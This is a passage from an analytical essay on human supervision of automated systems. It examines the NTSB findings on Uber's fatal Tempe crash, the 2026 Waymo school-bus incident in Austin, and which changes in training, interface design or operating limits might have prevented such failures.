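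The driver was there to make up for such failures. Nothing blocked her view of the woman during those 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she had spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console.

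Uber had given the operator at least three weeks of instruction, in a programme that included practice with dummies simulating jaywalkers, and she had since completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The company banned phone use at the wheel. The NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

Several of Uber's decisions left the driver as the only safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had carried two people, one watching the road from the driver's seat and one recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet made the recording easier and doing so let it run more cars. A camera filmed the driver, but Uber rarely checked the video. When it did check, between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the rest.

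Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

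The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

### A remote assistant's answer in Austin, 2026

In Tempe, the car should have stopped but didn't, and the driver failed to stop it. In Austin, Texas, a driverless Waymo correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading students, but a remote assistant's answer led it to start moving again. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the Austin incident.

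At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo self-driving car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo's software asked a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

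The earlier formula for unhandled failures assumes that a supervisor can only catch errors or miss them. In this case, the machine hadn't yet made an error when the assistant introduced one. The NTSB hasn't given a cause, and its preliminary account doesn't cover what the assistant saw, how long the assistant had to answer or what training Waymo had provided. The picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have seen other cars driving past and taken this as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. Calling this human error now would mean guessing about most of what an investigation is supposed to establish.

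The company's decisions are better documented. NHTSA began investigating Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025, and Waymo says it had updated its software by 17 November. On 20 November, Austin's school district wrote that five incidents had occurred that month after software updates, and asked Waymo not to operate around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). The 12 January incident happened during the morning pick-up.

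Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars instead of stopping or carrying on as before. He also asks what standard a company should use to decide when to suspend operations once it has proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law. On-leash supervision needs such a standard because supervisors have to reduce a machine's freedom when its record gets worse, as well as extend it when the record improves.

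### What would have broken the chain

The accounts support some rough judgements about which changes would have prevented each failure:

| | More training | A different interface | Narrower operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| F-18 | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Tempe | Probably not | Possibly | Yes |
| Austin | Unknown | Probably | Yes |

The case for training is strongest with the F-18 shootdown. An officer who had practised with launchers on standby and batteries in automatic mode would have been more likely to remember that "ready" meant "fire". The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot's software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. In Tempe, the driver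 knew what to do but wasn't watching the road, so a manager who regularly reviewed the video would probably have helped more than another week of instruction.

A better interface might have protected the F-18 even without more training. Commanders had turned the launcher's standby setting into an approval step, but nothing about the setting indicated that changing it would approve a shot. A separate "fire" command would have removed the ambiguity, though it would also have slowed the response to a real missile.

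In Tempe, Volvo's warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact. The driver began to steer about a second after she looked up. If she had braked at full force one second after the warning, she would have stopped in time, but if she had taken two seconds, she would have hit the pedestrian at about 30 mph. Automatic braking is therefore a better remedy than an alarm, as Bainbridge advised for failures that unfold in seconds.

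In Austin, the wrong "No" sent the car past children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have kept it waiting. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes anything that might be a loading bus. Both might misread the same unclear picture, but the second opinion would add only a few seconds at a place where the car ought to be waiting anyway.

Narrower operating conditions get a "Yes" in every row because a machine can't fail where nobody uses it. Restrictions also have drawbacks. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers that impractical against many ballistic missiles, and says it was lucky that no more came. If Waymo had stayed off the roads during school bus hours, some of its passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses.

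After the crash, Uber limited its tests to 25 mph, a speed at which the car can stop in about 7 metres, compared with 22 metres at 45 mph. It also went back to two people per car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber reported that, in a simulation of the crash, its revised software would have braked more than four seconds before impact. By then its engineers had changed several things and knew which crash the software would face, so the simulation doesn't show which change mattered most or how the car would handle other unexpected situations.

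### The cases nobody investigates

Investigators study cases where an arrangement failed, so their findings can't show how often it worked. The Tempe driver had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash, and nothing happened. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Measuring how much removing the second person raised the risk would require comparing trips with one person and trips with two, and counting the dangerous errors that each crew caught or missed.

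The Waymo figures don't give a meaningful failure rate either. In *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, CBS News reports Waymo's claim that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters each week, and did so better than people. Austin had recorded about two dozen violations by then, but that count covers one city, while Waymo's figure covers the whole country. Waymo also said that human drivers had once committed over 10,000 violations a year in Austin, but that total isn't comparable because there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars.

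In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified came after 17 November 2025. This shows that the fix didn't end the problem, but it could still have helped. If there were 10 incidents in the 10 weeks before an update and 15 in the 30 weeks after it, 60% would have come after the update even though the weekly rate halved. A growing fleet and more watchful school districts would also raise the later count.

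Knowing the outcome also makes a failure look easier to prevent than it was. Hawley saw this in the Army inquiry, which concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile. The investigators already knew which of that night's signals were true. In Tempe, a police officer driving toward the crash site could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, but he was driving at 5 mph and knew that someone would be standing there. The test shows that the street was bright enough to see a pedestrian at that distance, but it doesn't show how soon an attentive driver at 45 mph would have noticed the actual pedestrian.

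Hindsight also makes earlier warnings seem wiser. Hawley says he predicted Patriot's problems in a 1992 paper, and that one of the Army's investigators told him he had foreseen everything that happened. He may well be right, but he published a version of the paper only in 2005, after the shootdowns. Nobody keeps a list of warnings about other weapons that turned out to be wrong, so it's hard to know how seriously the Army should have taken his at the time.

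Hawley thinks specialists are good at predicting what kinds of error people will make with an automated system, but poor at predicting when or how many. Investigations are also generally better at identifying kinds of error than at showing how often they happen, so testers can take a kind of error from an investigation and measure its frequency themselves. Waymo, for example, could mix recorded scenes of school buses into its remote assistants' ordinary work and count the wrong answers.
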